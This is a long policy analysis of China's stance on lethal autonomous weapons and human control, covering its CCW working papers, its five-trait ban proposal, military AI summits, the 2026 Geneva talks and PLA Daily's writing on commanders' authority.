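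China's next paper, of 13 December 2021, dealt with military AI in general. Li Song, the ambassador who presented it to a CCW review conference, said that great powers especially should show restraint in developing AI weapons. He added that China opposed using AI to seek "absolute military superiority", according to the South China Morning Post. In the paper itself, China (2021) asked states to keep human oversight of military AI, use it ethically and prevent an arms race, aims that almost any government could endorse.

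China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (July 2022) remains its most precise public statement on human control. It divides autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" ones, which states should prohibit, and "acceptable" ones, which they should regulate. The five traits from 2018 reappear almost word for word, but they now describe only the unacceptable group. China thus accepted that the talks should also cover weapons outside its proposed ban, without widening the ban. For weapons with all five traits, China suggested that states could consider a legal instrument modelled on the CCW's protocol on blinding lasers.

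China says an acceptable weapon may be highly autonomous as long as it is "always under human control", meaning that people can use it in a secure, reliable and manageable way and suspend it at any time, and that it complies with the humanitarian-law principles of distinction, proportionality and precaution. These principles require an attacker to aim only at military targets, avoid excessive harm to civilians and take care beforehand. China does not ask that a person approve each attack, so a human "on the loop", who supervises the weapon and can intervene, is enough.

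The same conclusion follows from China's description of the "killing chain", which consists of observation, orientation, decision and action. China argues that autonomy at some of these stages does not necessarily make a weapon indiscriminate, and it does not say that the decision stage must be left to people. It describes autonomy as a way to carry out missions that people have assigned. A commander who gives a weapon its mission and can call it off fits this description, even if he never sees a target.

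### A swarm that its operator can recall

The table applies China's five traits to a hypothetical drone swarm, to the same swarm when the enemy jams its radio link, and to an ordinary anti-personnel mine. In the first case, a brigade sends 40 armed drones into an area behind enemy lines. The software searches for armoured vehicles, chooses among them and attacks without human approval. An operator 80 kilometres away watches a map and can order the whole swarm home.

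| Trait | China's definition, in short | Swarm with a recall order | Same swarm, radio jammed | Anti-personnel mine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lethality | Enough explosive or other means to kill | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Autonomy | No human intervention or control during the whole task | No, if the power to recall counts as control | Arguably yes | Yes, once laid |
| Impossible to terminate | No way to stop it after it starts | No | Yes, while the jamming lasts | Usually yes |
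| Indiscriminate killing | Kills regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets | No, it looks for armoured vehicles | No | Yes |
| Evolution | Learns by itself and expands its abilities beyond human expectations | No, its software is fixed | No | No |
| Does the ban apply? | Only with all five traits | No | No | No |

The recall order alone takes the swarm outside the ban, because the ban applies only if every answer in the column is "yes". Even if the brigade let the drones learn from each attack and improve in ways nobody predicted, the ban would not apply as long as the operator could call them back.

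A mine falls outside the definition because it lacks the fifth trait, the ability to learn, even though it kills whoever steps on it and nobody controls it after the engineers leave. China would probably answer that a mine is an automatic weapon, which it wants the experts to treat separately from autonomous weapons, and the CCW already has a separate protocol on mines. Even so, a drone that attacked everyone in its path and that nobody could stop would also fall outside the definition if its software were fixed.

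A weapon that escapes the ban is not necessarily acceptable. The jammed swarm belongs to neither of China's two categories, because it escapes the ban but nobody can suspend it "at any time" while the link is down. A swarm that its operator can recall, but whose software keeps mistaking farm machinery for tanks, also belongs to neither. It does not kill regardless of target, but it may still break the rule on distinction. China presents the two categories as a complete division, but many of the difficult cases lie between them, and the paper does not settle how states should treat those cases.

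An operator who can suspend the weapon may also have little control over any particular attack. Suppose, to use invented figures, that all 40 drones choose targets at the same moment and strike ten seconds later, and that the operator needs five seconds to judge each target. He can check only two before the strikes land. His recall order will stop the next round of attacks, so he is on the loop for the mission, but he is effectively out of the loop for most individual strikes. China's wording covers control of the mission but leaves open whether the operator must also be able to control each strike.

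### Is the ban too narrow?

China defends its approach partly on practical grounds. It regards the definition as key to negotiating any control measure and warns that broader talks would raise more concerns and produce less agreement, because civilians use much of the same technology. A reconnaissance drone may fly itself for hours without raising a humanitarian problem. China also points out that the CCW was never meant to prohibit all conventional weapons, and argues that general bans could weaken a country's legitimate defence.

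The last argument has some force. The ICRC's broader definition covers weapons already in service, including some that protect ships and bases from missiles. A government that relies on these weapons will not sign a treaty that bans every weapon it covers. China also cites a fair precedent, the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers. States could agree on it because it prohibits only lasers designed to blind people permanently and leaves armies free to use lasers for measuring distance or guiding bombs.

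Chinese delegates to the expert group have also told interviewers that they do not consider their definition narrow. They expected rapid progress to make weapons without any human oversight a real possibility soon, especially in technologically advanced countries such as the United States. A ban could be worthwhile to a government that fears American weapons of this kind, even if it covered no weapons in service today.

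In the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), Cambridge researcher Gerald Mako argues that the ban is too narrow because a weapon must show all five traits at once. It leaves out a wide range of emerging systems, many of which China is developing, that could still fail to tell civilians from combatants in crowded or changing settings. He also thinks it becomes much harder to identify the responsible commander when a weapon is highly but not quite fully autonomous. He calls China's position comfortable and low-risk.

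The fourth trait, killing regardless of target, supports his argument in a way he does not spell out. Humanitarian law already forbids attacks that do not distinguish between soldiers and civilians. If the ban applies only to weapons with this trait, it applies only to weapons that no army could lawfully use anyway. Few commanders would want such a weapon either, since a machine that nobody can stop and that changes unpredictably may attack the side that launched it. China would therefore give up very little by accepting its own proposal.

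If China kept the first three traits and dropped the other two, the ban would cover lethal weapons that nobody controls and nobody can stop. It would still allow the recallable swarm and an air-defence battery with a halt switch. But it might prohibit an anti-ship missile that finds its target with its own seeker and has no recall link, depending on whether the order to launch counts as human control. Every navy with such missiles would have a reason to object. The last two traits therefore keep some ordinary weapons out of the ban as well as future ones, and it is unclear from the proposal's text alone which of these mattered more to China.

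The scheme's rules for acceptable weapons are weaker than its ban. China supports "tiered and categorized regulation", training for the people who develop and use the weapons, and "necessary human-machine interaction" throughout a weapon's life. But it adds that countries should decide on their own measures according to their national situation, so outsiders would have to trust each government's account of itself. Mako notes that China, as a party to Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, must review the legality of new weapons but reveals very little about these reviews. He adds that other major powers are not much more open.

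He also writes that Chinese delegates insist on "meaningful human control", a phrase common in the Geneva debate. China's 2022 proposal refers only to "human control". The difference matters because critics use "meaningful" to exclude cases where an operator has a veto but no time to use it. China's explanation is that people can suspend the weapon at any time, but it includes no requirement for how much time or information they must have.

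### Later papers and the 2025 white paper

Since 2022 China has repeated its general principles more often than it has refined its test. Xinhua (2022) reported that China submitted a further paper to the CCW in November 2022, on the ethics of AI, and that Li Song told the meeting AI should be safe, reliable and controllable. China had invited "more specific evaluation criteria" for autonomy and evolution in its 2022 proposal, but according to Mako, it kept the requirement that all five traits be present unchanged in its contributions up to the expert sessions of 2025.

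In a 2024 statement, China backed a binding treaty "when conditions are ripe", and it told a UN General Assembly committee much the same in October 2025. According to Mako, this means countries must first agree on definitions and on what the rules should cover. Agreement in the CCW requires China's consent, so China can decide whether the conditions are ripe. It can support a treaty in principle indefinitely while the argument over the definition continues.

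China's *Working paper* (2025), one of two documents that appeared on 27 November 2025, was a submission to the CCW. It called the treaty "the most appropriate forum" for discussing autonomous weapons and asked states to keep building consensus. It repeated that military AI should be people-centred, comply with international law and minimise unintended casualties. It did not mention the five traits, and most of its other proposals concerned landmines and aid to poorer countries.

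The other was a government white paper, a type of document that ranks much higher in the Chinese system: the State Council Information Office's *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025). Its section on conventional weapons promises to strengthen arms-control law while balancing security needs against humanitarian concerns. The section covers firearms, ammunition, the arms trade and mine clearance, with figures for the landmines Chinese peacekeepers have removed. It affirms China's duties under the CCW but does not cover autonomous weapons.

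AI appears in a separate chapter on emerging fields, together with outer space and cyberspace, which raises the subject's political standing. The scholar Tianjiao Jiang writes in *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies* that this was the first time China had given these fields their own chapter in such a paper. He takes it as a sign that China wants a more active role in arms control, and connects it to Beijing's worry that new technologies blur the lines between traditional and modern warfare.

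### Three summits and one signature

Governments also discuss military AI outside the UN, at the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The summit declarations are not binding, so signing one commits a government to little, while refusing attracts attention. China endorsed the declaration of the first summit, in The Hague in 2023. Hiebert recounts in *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* that more than 60 countries, including the United States, signed a "Blueprint for Action" at the second summit, in Seoul in 2024, but China abstained. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 participating countries signed the "Pathways to Action", and neither China nor the United States was among them.

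The new text was meant to put the ideas of the first two summits into practice. Hiebert reports that it drew on advice from an expert commission, which wanted human responsibility built into military AI from design and testing to use in the field. Support fell as the declarations moved from principles towards practice. That pattern is consistent with a government that likes the principle but wants no outside rules for applying it, though in 2026 this is as true of the United States as of China.

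China restated the principle of human control in A Coruña but declined to sign the declaration on military AI. Li Chijiang, the foreign ministry official who led its delegation, called for weapon systems that "always remain under human control", according to the ministry's readout, which Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* reproduces in English. He also said that China would advance military intelligentisation, stay out of an AI arms race and keep its policy transparent. The promise of transparency is hard to reconcile with the PLA's practice, since the Central Military Commission keeps even its 2020 guidelines on joint operations secret.

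The readout gives no reason for the refusal. Jin Liang, a reporter at Beijing Daily, offered several, which Geopolitechs summarises. He wrote that China doubted vague phrases such as "responsible use", saw no mechanism to offset the advantage of countries that had developed the technology early, and feared that the declaration would entrench Western dominance. He added that China was catching up quickly in military AI and needed room for its own research, development and deployment. He also thought that China and the United States shared two obstacles. Secrecy makes any rule hard to verify, so each side fears that the other will cheat, and the technology changes faster than diplomats can write rules.

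Jin is a journalist and does not speak for the foreign ministry, but his article ran in a party newspaper. The reasons he gives are not especially flattering. His complaint about vagueness would apply equally to China's own formula of "human control". His remark about room for deployment is more revealing, because it suggests that even a non-binding text looked like a constraint.

Two months after the Seoul summit, Xi agreed with President Biden that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, so China's refusal to endorse a declaration does not necessarily mean that it rejects the contents. China has regularly asked for rules to be written at the UN, where it has an equal voice and often a veto. Its record at REAIM is therefore better evidence of where it wants to negotiate than of how much human control it wants.

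### The March 2026 statement and the talks with Washington

A month after A Coruña, Jiang Bin made the remarks on "human primacy" quoted at the start. They followed several American decisions. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, ordered the Pentagon to remove bureaucratic barriers to AI. According to Hiebert's description of the memo, Hegseth foresaw AI agents in everything from campaign planning to "kill chain execution". Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, then refused to license its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous lethal weapons. On 27 February the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk, which shut it out of business with military contractors.

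American forces relied on Claude in operations against Iran within hours of that decision, according to reports in the Wall Street Journal and Axios that Hiebert cites. They used it through a larger command system to assess intelligence, plan strikes and simulate possible battles. Claude was also reportedly important to the January raid that captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro.

Jiang's reply went beyond demanding human control of weapons. TRT World reported that he objected to using AI to violate other countries' sovereignty, to "allowing AI to excessively affect war decisions" and to letting algorithms determine life and death. He said all this could weaken accountability and lead to a loss of control over the technology, and warned that the future shown in the film *The Terminator* might come true. He also condemned the pursuit of "absolute military dominance" through AI, in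 nearly the same terms Li Song had used in December 2021.

The objection about war decisions is unusual for an official Chinese statement because it concerns advice as well as weapons. The word "excessively" implies that AI may affect such decisions to some extent, but Jiang did not say how much would be too much. According to the accounts Hiebert cites, the Americans mostly used Claude as decision-support software. China's 2022 proposal would not restrict this use, since it covers only weapons platforms with a lethal payload. Jiang was thus criticising a practice that China has not proposed to ban and that PLA authors recommend for their own headquarters.

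After a summit between Trump and Xi, Washington announced on 25 September 2026 a channel with Beijing for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". China's statement the next day called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The next exchange was due by November. If the incident channel extends to military systems, Beijing could use it in a crisis to explain, for example, that nobody had ordered an uncrewed Chinese boat to ram an American destroyer. But such a channel operates after something has gone wrong, and it does not determine who must approve a weapon's action beforehand.

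### The Geneva decision of November 2026

The larger negotiation reached its deadline in the same autumn. The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, as its chair told a United Nations preparatory meeting, so China did not block it. In October the UN General Assembly voted on a resolution calling for negotiations. A similar resolution in 2025 had won 156 votes, with the United States and Russia against and China abstaining. This time 163 states voted in favour, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026). China was not among the five that voted against, which were the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea.

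The CCW's review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reported that seven countries, among them Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had proposed to start negotiating rules to limit machines' ability to kill without human control. Russia objected to the agenda on the first day and blocked formal negotiations all week, so delegates worked informally. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines.

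Magnus Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text was weakened. He works for a group that campaigns for a treaty, so his judgements are partisan, but his account of the drafts is detailed. Early in the week, most states backed a mandate to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. On Friday the draft proposed a "framework protocol", and later an instrument with both binding and non-binding elements. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the text still called for states to "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia rejected this wording. By 3:30 a.m., "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

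States finally agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", and the experts will report back in 2028. The decision does not mention a legally binding text, according to Politico's account, cited in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a significant achievement but conceded that others might see the glass as half empty. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots called the mandate watered down.

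China hardly appears in these accounts. Løvold blames Russia and the United States. Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel had also resisted binding rules alongside the Americans, and their list does not include China. This could mean that China was willing to negotiate, or equally that it had no need to object once Russia had. The public record does not show which is right. China did accept the final decision, since any party could have blocked it.

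The outcome suits China's stated position fairly well. The talks stay in the forum it prefers, consensus still applies, and states have not settled what the instrument will prohibit. Russia's refusal also weakens one defence of the five-part test, that only a narrow ban could be acceptable to all the military powers. Russia would not agree to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions" even after the majority dropped its demand for a treaty, so it might have blocked a narrow ban too. If the experts begin drafting prohibitions before 2028, China will have to say whether it still requires all five traits.

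## The view that China means to keep commanders in charge

One view is that the Chinese record is sincere, and that the PLA wants AI to sort information, propose plans and steer weapons while officers keep the authority to decide. This principle appears year after year in a newspaper that the Central Military Commission controls. It also suits a party that depends on its army's obedience, and it is consistent with the doubts that Chinese officers express about the software.

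On this view, a commander who sets a drone's mission and can call it back is still in charge, even without approving every shot. The view is therefore consistent with having a human on the loop as well as in the loop. It would be wrong if the PLA intended to field weapons that nobody could stop, or to let software make a headquarters' decisions while officers merely signed the orders.

### Eight years of PLA Daily

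Most of the evidence comes from Jaehwan Lim, who teaches international relations at Aoyama Gakuin University. For his August 2026 study, he collected more than 145,000 PLA Daily articles from January 2018 to June 2026 and selected about 57,000 that deal with AI, command or party control. Many of these have little to do with AI. The selected articles average about 6,700 a year, but even in 2025 only 2,513 articles mentioned AI, "intelligentization" or unmanned systems.

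Lim searched the full text of the articles for combinations of Chinese keywords and nearby phrases. He did not sort the articles by hand or use an automated classifier. He counted an article as affirming the commander's authority if it did so explicitly, in phrases such as "the commander decides", "humans bear final responsibility" or "human-in-the-loop". He found 45 such articles from 2018 and 153 from 2025.

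Other researchers can repeat this method, but it doesn't show how an author uses a phrase. The PLA Daily article on human-on-the-loop command, for instance, treats human-in-the-loop command as an intermediate stage, but a keyword search might count the article as support for the commander's authority. A search would also miss an author who made the same point in unusual words. Lim therefore treats his numbers as a measure of how often the newspaper frames the issue in a certain way, not as a close reading of each article.

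The message in the articles Lim cites hardly changes. In 2018 a contributor wrote that humans remain the "leading factor" in war however far AI advances. In 2025 another wrote that AI cannot settle who holds command authority, because only a human commander can bear the risk and responsibility of war. The message has continued since Lim's data end. On 3 December 2026 a contributor to PLA Daily wrote that the way to meet the challenge of algorithms is to reaffirm that human wisdom is irreplaceable in war decisions. The contributor argued that algorithms calculate quickly and recognise patterns, while people understand complex situations, make value judgements and bear the ultimate responsibility.

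But Lim overstates the newspaper's consistency. He writes that since the early years of the AI boom it has insisted on the commander's authority whenever it discusses who should hold command. Yet in 2019 it printed Li Minghai's forecast of strategic decisions made without people, and the proposal by Yuan Yun and his colleagues to let command systems authorise attacks in air defence. Lim says that the idea of AI replacing commanders receives almost no support in the newspaper, but he doesn't count the articles that question or limit the commander's role, so it is unclear how many appeared alongside the 153 affirmations of 2025.

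### More emphasis, or more articles about AI?

Lim writes that PLA Daily repeats the message "with increasing frequency", but growth in AI coverage accounts for most of the increase.

| PLA Daily articles | 2018 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentioning AI, intelligentization or unmanned systems | 967 | 2,513 | 2.6-fold |
| Linking AI to command | – | – | roughly threefold |
| Affirming the commander's final authority | 45 | 153 | 3.4-fold |
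| Affirmations as a share of AI coverage | 4.7% | 6.1% | 1.3-fold |

If the share had stayed at its 2018 level, the AI articles of 2025 would have included about 117 affirmations. So about 72 of the 108 additional affirmations came from the growth of AI coverage, and the other 36 from a higher share.

Even those 36 may overstate the change. An article about robots that carry supplies has no reason to mention who commands, so it is fairer to count only articles that link AI to command. Lim says the number of such articles roughly tripled. If it exactly tripled, an unchanged rate would have produced 135 affirmations, 18 fewer than he found. If it grew 3.4-fold, which "roughly tripled" could just about cover, the rate did not rise at all. The starting number is also so small that 14 more affirmations in 2018 would have made the two shares of AI coverage equal.

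These figures are therefore weak evidence that PLA Daily's AI coverage stresses the commander's authority more than it used to, but much better evidence that the emphasis has held steady while interest in AI grew quickly. Steadiness supports the view that China means to keep commanders in charge nearly as well as growth would. If the commission were preparing to abandon the principle, its editors could have let it fade as coverage became more enthusiastic, and they have not. Lim also writes that enthusiasm for AI has not crowded out the message. However, his keyword search found no statement of the principle in about 94% of AI-related articles from 2025.

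### Commitment and sincerity

Lim calls the repetition evidence "not of institutional sincerity but of institutional commitment," meaning that it shows which position the PLA has kept endorsing but not what its officers privately believe.

The PLA can be committed to keeping commanders in charge even if some of its officers privately disagree, and that commitment constrains them. A colonel in charge of a missile brigade who thinks software should decide when to fire could not easily argue in print that commanders are unnecessary. If he wanted a system that fires by itself, he would have to present it as one that serves the commander. A general who wanted to change the policy openly would have to explain away eight years of articles.

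The commitment is more believable because PLA Daily's contributors write mainly for China's own troops, whereas diplomats address foreigners, whom they may have reason to mislead. If the commission wanted officers to leave decisions to machines, telling them about 150 times a year that commanders decide would be poor preparation. Foreign analysts also read the newspaper, as its editors must know, but the commission could hardly mislead them without also confusing its own officers.

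Still, an institution can keep publishing a position while its leaders act against it. Lim thinks Xi is doing this by purging experienced commanders and investing in AI.

### What the party has to lose

The Communist Party has its own reasons to want people in command. It controls the PLA by promoting officers, teaching them its ideology, placing political commissars beside them and punishing the disloyal, and none of these methods works on software. If a weapon chose its own targets and struck an American destroyer, it could start a war that Xi had not chosen. That would be especially serious in a system that, as Lim describes it, channels operational authority through Xi and his personal staff.

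Bresnick told Military Times that Chinese leaders also want to control the information that AI systems draw on or produce, because they worry it might contradict Xi's ideas and the party's. For example, a planning model might rate an operation that Xi favours as hopeless, whereas an officer who reached the same conclusion would know when not to say so.

PLA Daily's contributors seldom argue from party control themselves. In Lim's corpus, operational arguments for human command outnumber arguments from party control by well over 20 to one, and contributors write about the commander, the battlefield and the chain of command much more often than party leadership. They defend the commander's role on the grounds that nobody can hold a machine accountable for a war, not that the commander embodies the party's authority.

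Lim warns against reading too much into this ratio. Professional responsibility and party control are not separate in the PLA, so an author can make a political point in operational language. An author who defends the commander's authority may be protecting the officer corps from political interference as well as from algorithms. The subject matter may also explain part of the imbalance, since an article about who decides in battle almost has to use the word "commander" but can easily omit "party leadership". The ratio therefore neither confirms nor refutes the political explanation, which is based on how the Chinese system works and not on what the contributors write.

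The party's desire to control the military could also be a reason to give machines more authority. Lim cites a Foreign Affairs article of March 2026 in which Bresnick, Emelia Probasco and Cole McFaul argue that China's leaders do not fully trust the military chain of command. They suggest that the leadership may use decision-support systems to compensate for a "weak and inexperienced" officer corps. A leader with such doubts might prefer a missile that attacks exactly what headquarters programmed it to attack over a captain who uses his own judgement. According to InternetUA, Xi called for wider military use of autonomous systems and AI in July 2026, at a study session of the Politburo, the party's top leadership body.

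The two arguments may apply to different levels of command. The party has strong reasons to let only people decide whether to fight, where and against whom, because a mistake could threaten its rule. It has much less reason to insist that a lieutenant decide whether to launch a single interceptor. The party's fear of losing control is therefore a good reason to expect senior commanders to stay in charge, but it tells us little about whether an air-defence battery may fire by itself.

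### Doubts about the software

Chinese officers also have practical reasons for caution. To find out whether the PLA overlooks AI's weaknesses, Takagi, a colonel in Japan's Ground Self-Defense Force, examined all of the about 370 articles on military theory that PLA Daily printed in 2023. Of these, 132 referred to intelligentization. Forty articles discussed how AI could help with military decisions, more than discussed any other use he lists. Another 27 dealt with unmanned weapons, 14 with operations to influence what an enemy's soldiers and civilians think, and ten with battlefield awareness.

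The contributors named a wide range of dangers:

- Unmanned weapons might escape control and act against their operator's intentions.
- Bias in the training data, whether accidental or planted, might make a system malfunction.
- Unmanned weapons might make an unintended first strike more likely.
- Military operations might move faster than political leaders can decide, so that a crisis escalates without anyone intending it.
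- A system might kill civilians indiscriminately, because it has no ethics or empathy and does not understand the laws of war.

On the last danger, Takagi cites the argument that people should regulate AI's behaviour by keeping a human in the loop. Takagi does not report how many articles raise each danger, so it is unclear which dangers worry PLA authors most.

Contributors to these articles objected that machine learning usually needs large amounts of labelled data, such as photographs already marked as "tank" or "lorry", while reconnaissance images and intercepted messages arrive without labels. The enemy also mixes false signals with true ones, and fighting in several domains at once distorts the data further. Because current methods look for correlations, a system trained on such material may learn the wrong ones. Contributors also complained that ChatGPT predicts the next word without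 understanding its errors, and that it gives random answers on military subjects that its training data do not cover.

Concern about data has grown faster than the message about commanders. Lim counted about 340 articles that link AI to training data, data quality, sampling or data governance. The number rose from nine in 2018 to 77 in 2025, with another 71 in the first half of 2026. Their share of AI coverage also rose, from about 0.9 to 3.1 per cent. Contributors warned that a model trained on skewed data might direct fire at secondary targets, and that narrow training sets produce software with "high score, low ability". These articles may not all be sceptical about AI, since an officer may want better data so that he can trust the machine with more.

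On 5 November 2026 a contributor to PLA Daily wrote that AI has greatly improved how widely commanders can see, how fast they can calculate and how precisely they can act, but has not removed uncertainty from command. The contributor argued that uncertainty is now hidden in every link of the chain. For example, a commander may see twelve enemy vehicles on a clean digital map without knowing that the software guessed the positions of four. If this is right, better displays make experienced commanders more necessary, because somebody has to know when to distrust the displays.

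Sophie Wushuang Yi told Military Times that China takes a "cautious official posture" towards military AI, and that its public position is much more hedged than Western coverage commonly assumes. Yi is a postdoctoral teaching fellow at Tsinghua University's Schwarzman College and a non-resident fellow at the Grandview Institution in Beijing, according to the Lowy Institute. She also said that scholars admit in the open academic literature that China cannot currently close the overall gap with the United States.

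Yi gives two reasons for the caution. The first is that the PLA lacks the real operational data that American forces have gathered over decades of fighting abroad. The second is unresolved tensions in doctrine, because effective use of AI requires decentralised decisions while the PLA has a deeply embedded culture of centralised command. The first reason would weaken if the PLA fought a war or found a good substitute for combat data. The second could last longer, but Yi does not predict that centralised command will prevail. She is assessing China's general attitude to military AI and does not claim that the PLA has rules on who approves a strike.

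In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Xiao (2025), another Tsinghua scholar, wants China and the United States to discuss how to maintain human control over AI. Xiao treats the understanding between Xi and Biden on nuclear weapons as a precedent. The paper is further evidence that Chinese experts take the problem seriously, though neither Xiao nor Yi speaks for the PLA.

Doubts about today's software support this view only while the software is poor. Some of the contributors Takagi read expect AI to take over in three phases. In the first, it improves human decisions, for example by answering a commander's questions about similar wars in history. In the second, it drafts reconnaissance plans, firing plans and eventually whole operational plans under the commander's guidance. In the third, it dominates battlefield decisions from planning to combat. These contributors think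 AI is likely to reach the third phase, citing its high scores in law and biology exams. Even the claim that humans will remain supreme on the battlefield is limited to the period before AI surpasses human intelligence.

According to Takagi, some PLA authors hope that new forms of warfare will make many of today's military difficulties irrelevant. The comparison is with London early in the 20th century, when nobody could solve the problem of manure from the city's 300,000 horses until the motor car replaced them. Takagi concludes that the PLA is deeply aware of AI's dangers, and of the possibility that it is overestimating the technology, but is pressing ahead because it expects AI to change how wars are fought.

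PLA Daily urges speed as well as caution. Liu, in *Iran war shows ‘strategic value’ of AI for China’s military*, reports that a commentary in the paper called on the PLA to integrate AI faster. The commentary described the American and Israeli campaign against Iran as the first war in which armed forces had used AI throughout the cycle of operations, from analysing intelligence to assessing the results. An army can use AI at every stage and still leave the final decision to a commander. But as software takes over more of the intermediate steps, the commander relies more on work that he has not done and may not have time to check.

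### Can a slogan bind without a rule?

Critics can answer that the principle is a slogan rather than a rule. PLA Daily has stated it hundreds of times without telling an air-defence crew when it may switch to automatic fire. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes a related criticism, that Beijing's public statements on AI are "cheap talk", easy to make and therefore not very revealing. It recommends also reading what PLA officers and others in the defence world write. On human control, though, officers' articles are almost as general as the official statements.

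Slogans can matter a great deal in the PLA. "The party commands the gun" is a slogan, and nobody doubts that the party means it, because commissars, party committees and disciplinary inspectors enforce it throughout the force. Outsiders can see no comparable means of enforcing the slogan that commanders decide. The commission's secret regulations may provide one, but those who believe China means to keep commanders in charge cannot cite the regulations as evidence without knowing what they contain.

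Even without detailed rules, the principle could affect behaviour by making officers fear blame. If PLA Daily keeps telling officers that a human bears the final responsibility, an officer who switches a battery to automatic fire has to expect that someone will be punished if it shoots down an airliner, and that it may be him. Because no published text specifies who would be responsible, everyone involved in the decision has a reason to be careful. Some would refuse to use automatic mode or would refer the decision to a superior. Others might protect themselves by approving every shot the software proposed, so that a human decision was recorded each time but little human judgement was used. Whether the principle led to real caution or empty approvals would depend on training and on how superiors treated mistakes.

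Stephen Chen writes in the South China Morning Post that China forbids AI to lead its armed forces. Scientists at the National Defense University's Joint Operations College in Shijiazhuang have built a "virtual commander" that imitates a human one, including his experience, personality and flaws. It holds supreme command in large computer wargames but is not allowed outside the laboratory. If this is a formal ban, it would be strong evidence that China means to keep commanders in charge. However, Bresnick found no official guidance on how AI fits into the PLA's concepts, and even a ban on AI commanders would leave open how much a human commander may delegate to a weapon.

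At least some Chinese writers seem to think that rules should come first. "Military Rules Come before Algorithms" (军规先于算法), published in PLA Daily on 1 October 2026, argues that a technical advantage does not turn into fighting power by itself, and that muskets, tanks and nuclear weapons changed war only through organisation, tactics and command. By that argument, the PLA will have to work out how its officers will command intelligent weapons before it can use them well.

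## The view that the texts leave room for machines to decide

Other analysts read the same articles and expect the PLA to give machines a growing share of its decisions. They point out that PLA theorists predict combat will become too fast for human thought, and regard speed as a way to win. The same theorists describe human control so loosely that an officer who sets a weapon's goals beforehand, or reads the damage report afterwards, could claim to have exercised it. Once fighting is fast enough, nothing in the published principle would stop the PLA from letting software choose targets and fire.

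On this view, Chinese statements that humans make the decisions could be sincere even if machines choose when to fire, since a commander who only sets the mission is still deciding something. The view would be wrong if a binding rule required a person to approve every attack, or if China's leaders would rather lose an engagement than let a machine fire without human approval.

### The argument from speed

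In the earlier air-defence example, a missile flying at 300 metres a second left the operator 27 seconds to act. At 450 metres a second, the operator would have only about four, because classifying the track and launching the interceptor take as long as before. Training cannot make up for the lost time. The army has to either accept more hits or let the battery fire by itself, and an enemy who knows that the battery needs a person's approval to fire has a good reason to buy faster missiles.

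PLA theorists extend this reasoning to war as a whole. *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare* (Pollpeter and Kerrigan, 2021), a study for the research centre CNA, reports that Chinese writers expect AI to speed up the entire "OODA loop" (observe, orient, decide, act), the American colonel John Boyd's model of decision-making. Some expect decisions to take milliseconds or even nanoseconds instead of seconds.

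These figures matter little for most weapons. A missile flying at 450 metres a second covers less than half a metre in a millisecond, so a battery that decides in a millisecond gains almost nothing by deciding faster. Such speeds are useful mainly in jamming and network defence, where the attack is also electronic. Pollpeter and Kerrigan warn that opinions in these newspapers may not match what the technology can do.

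An army can also gain time by detecting missiles from further away. If the radar picked up the faster missile at 40 kilometres instead of 20, the operator would have about 49 seconds, more than he had against the slower one. Some of the writers in the CNA study expect AI to lengthen warning times, so AI could give the operator back some of the time he loses when it speeds up the fight. An attacker who chooses when to strike a fixed target may have hours to examine it. The argument from speed is therefore strong for last-minute defence but much weaker for a planned attack.

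### Kania and the battlefield "singularity"

This reading goes back largely to the analyst Elsa Kania. In *China's Quest for an AI Revolution in Warfare* (2017), she reported that some PLA thinkers anticipated a battlefield "singularity", when combat would move too fast for human minds to follow. She took the term from a March 2016 article by Chen Hanghui, who was affiliated with the Nanjing Army Command College. That spring, Google's Go program AlphaGo beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol. The PLA held high-level workshops on the match, and influential strategists concluded that AI could play an integral part in wartime decisions.

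Kania also quoted Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, who headed the Central Military Commission's science and technology body. Liu expected AI to transform how the PLA fights and warned, "Whoever doesn't disrupt will be disrupted!" He ranked far above Chen, but he did not say who should approve a strike.

The boldest part of Kania's argument rests more on the PLA's habits than on its texts. Senior PLA officers dislike delegating, and some use modern communications for "skip-echelon command" (越级指挥), bypassing the ranks in between to direct a unit or even a weapon. Kania suggested that leaders who distrust their subordinates might find AI attractive, and that in the long term they might rely on it more than on human judgement. She added that keeping a human in the loop might at some point become "a liability", which is her own phrase and not a quotation from a PLA text.

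She hedged nearly all of this with "could" and "may", and described the PLA as still speculating and experimenting. In later work she said she did not consider Chen's view official or entirely authoritative.

Kania (2020), in *"AI Weapons" in Chinese Military Innovation*, also reversed the earlier argument about centralised command. Chinese leaders prize consolidated control, she wrote, and may therefore be unwilling to hand it to individual humans, "let alone machines". If this preference can explain both delegating to AI and refusing to, it cannot be used to predict which the PLA will do. She found no clear evidence that the PLA was more inclined than other armed forces to remove people from decisions, and expected it to keep humans in the loop, or at least on the loop, in the near term. She still worried that operational convenience could override safety if a human in the loop became a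 liability.

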